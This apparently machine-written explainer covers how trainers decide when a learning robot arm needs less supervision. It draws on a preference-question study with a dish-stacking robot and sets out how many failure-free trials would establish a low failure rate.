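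All three systems worked on a tabletop, and the papers evaluate them mainly by success, training time and how often anything intervened. These measures can show when a robot gets stuck, misses its grasp or fails to seat a plug. They can also show some disturbance to other objects, since picking up an eggplant counted as a success in the June tests only if the robot didn't disturb the objects around it.

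Test scores would usually miss harm that didn't stop the robot from finishing. An arm that scraped the socket or swung close to someone's hand could still get a perfect score. AutoSERL avoids obstacles because its demonstration avoided them, so it offers no protection for a vase added later. Deng and colleagues say that human supervision remains important for failures that are rare, unsafe or unlike anything in the robot's experience. A few dozen test attempts are also least likely to include these failures.

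### Can people tell that a robot is ready?

To decide when to stop watching, a trainer must judge what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) found in *Here's What I've Learned* that this judgement depends on what the robot shows the trainer.

In their experiments, a robot arm learned people's preferences by showing them two movements and asking which was better. Suppose the robot has learned where to stack the plates but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot may compare a low movement that stacks the plates with a high one that doesn't. A person watching would conclude that the robot still hasn't learned where the plates go. A question that compared two heights and stacked the plates correctly both times would better show the person what the robot has learned.

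Ten people taught a robot to stack dishes by answering up to 12 questions, and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. By the researchers' measure, it was usually ready after two to four questions. Nobody declared it ready when it asked only the most informative questions, but people typically stopped after about six when its questions also revealed what it had learned.

These people were too cautious, which is the better mistake to make. But the robot could always learn the stacking task, so the test gave them little chance to trust a robot that would never be ready. A second task comes closer to that, because the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this with the revealing questions, but with the purely informative ones they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned.

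"Ready" here meant that the robot had learned its user's preferences. It might still drop a plate, which questions about preferences would not have revealed.

### How much evidence is enough?

A robot that fails 5.8% of the time would still succeed in all 50 attempts in one test out of 20, so 50 straight successes are not conclusive. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a designer would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Those attempts would also have to resemble the robot's real work, including its difficult parts.

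Counting a robot's successful attempts is feasible for an action that takes a few seconds and does no harm when it fails, like picking up a sponge, but much less practical for carrying a vase. Supervision can therefore end for one kind of action at a time, starting with those the robot can undo, while the trainer still approves anything irreversible. The designer should keep testing the robot at random after the trainer has stopped watching, as UniIntervene++ does during training with its unassisted stretches. The count of successful attempts has to restart each time the robot retrains.
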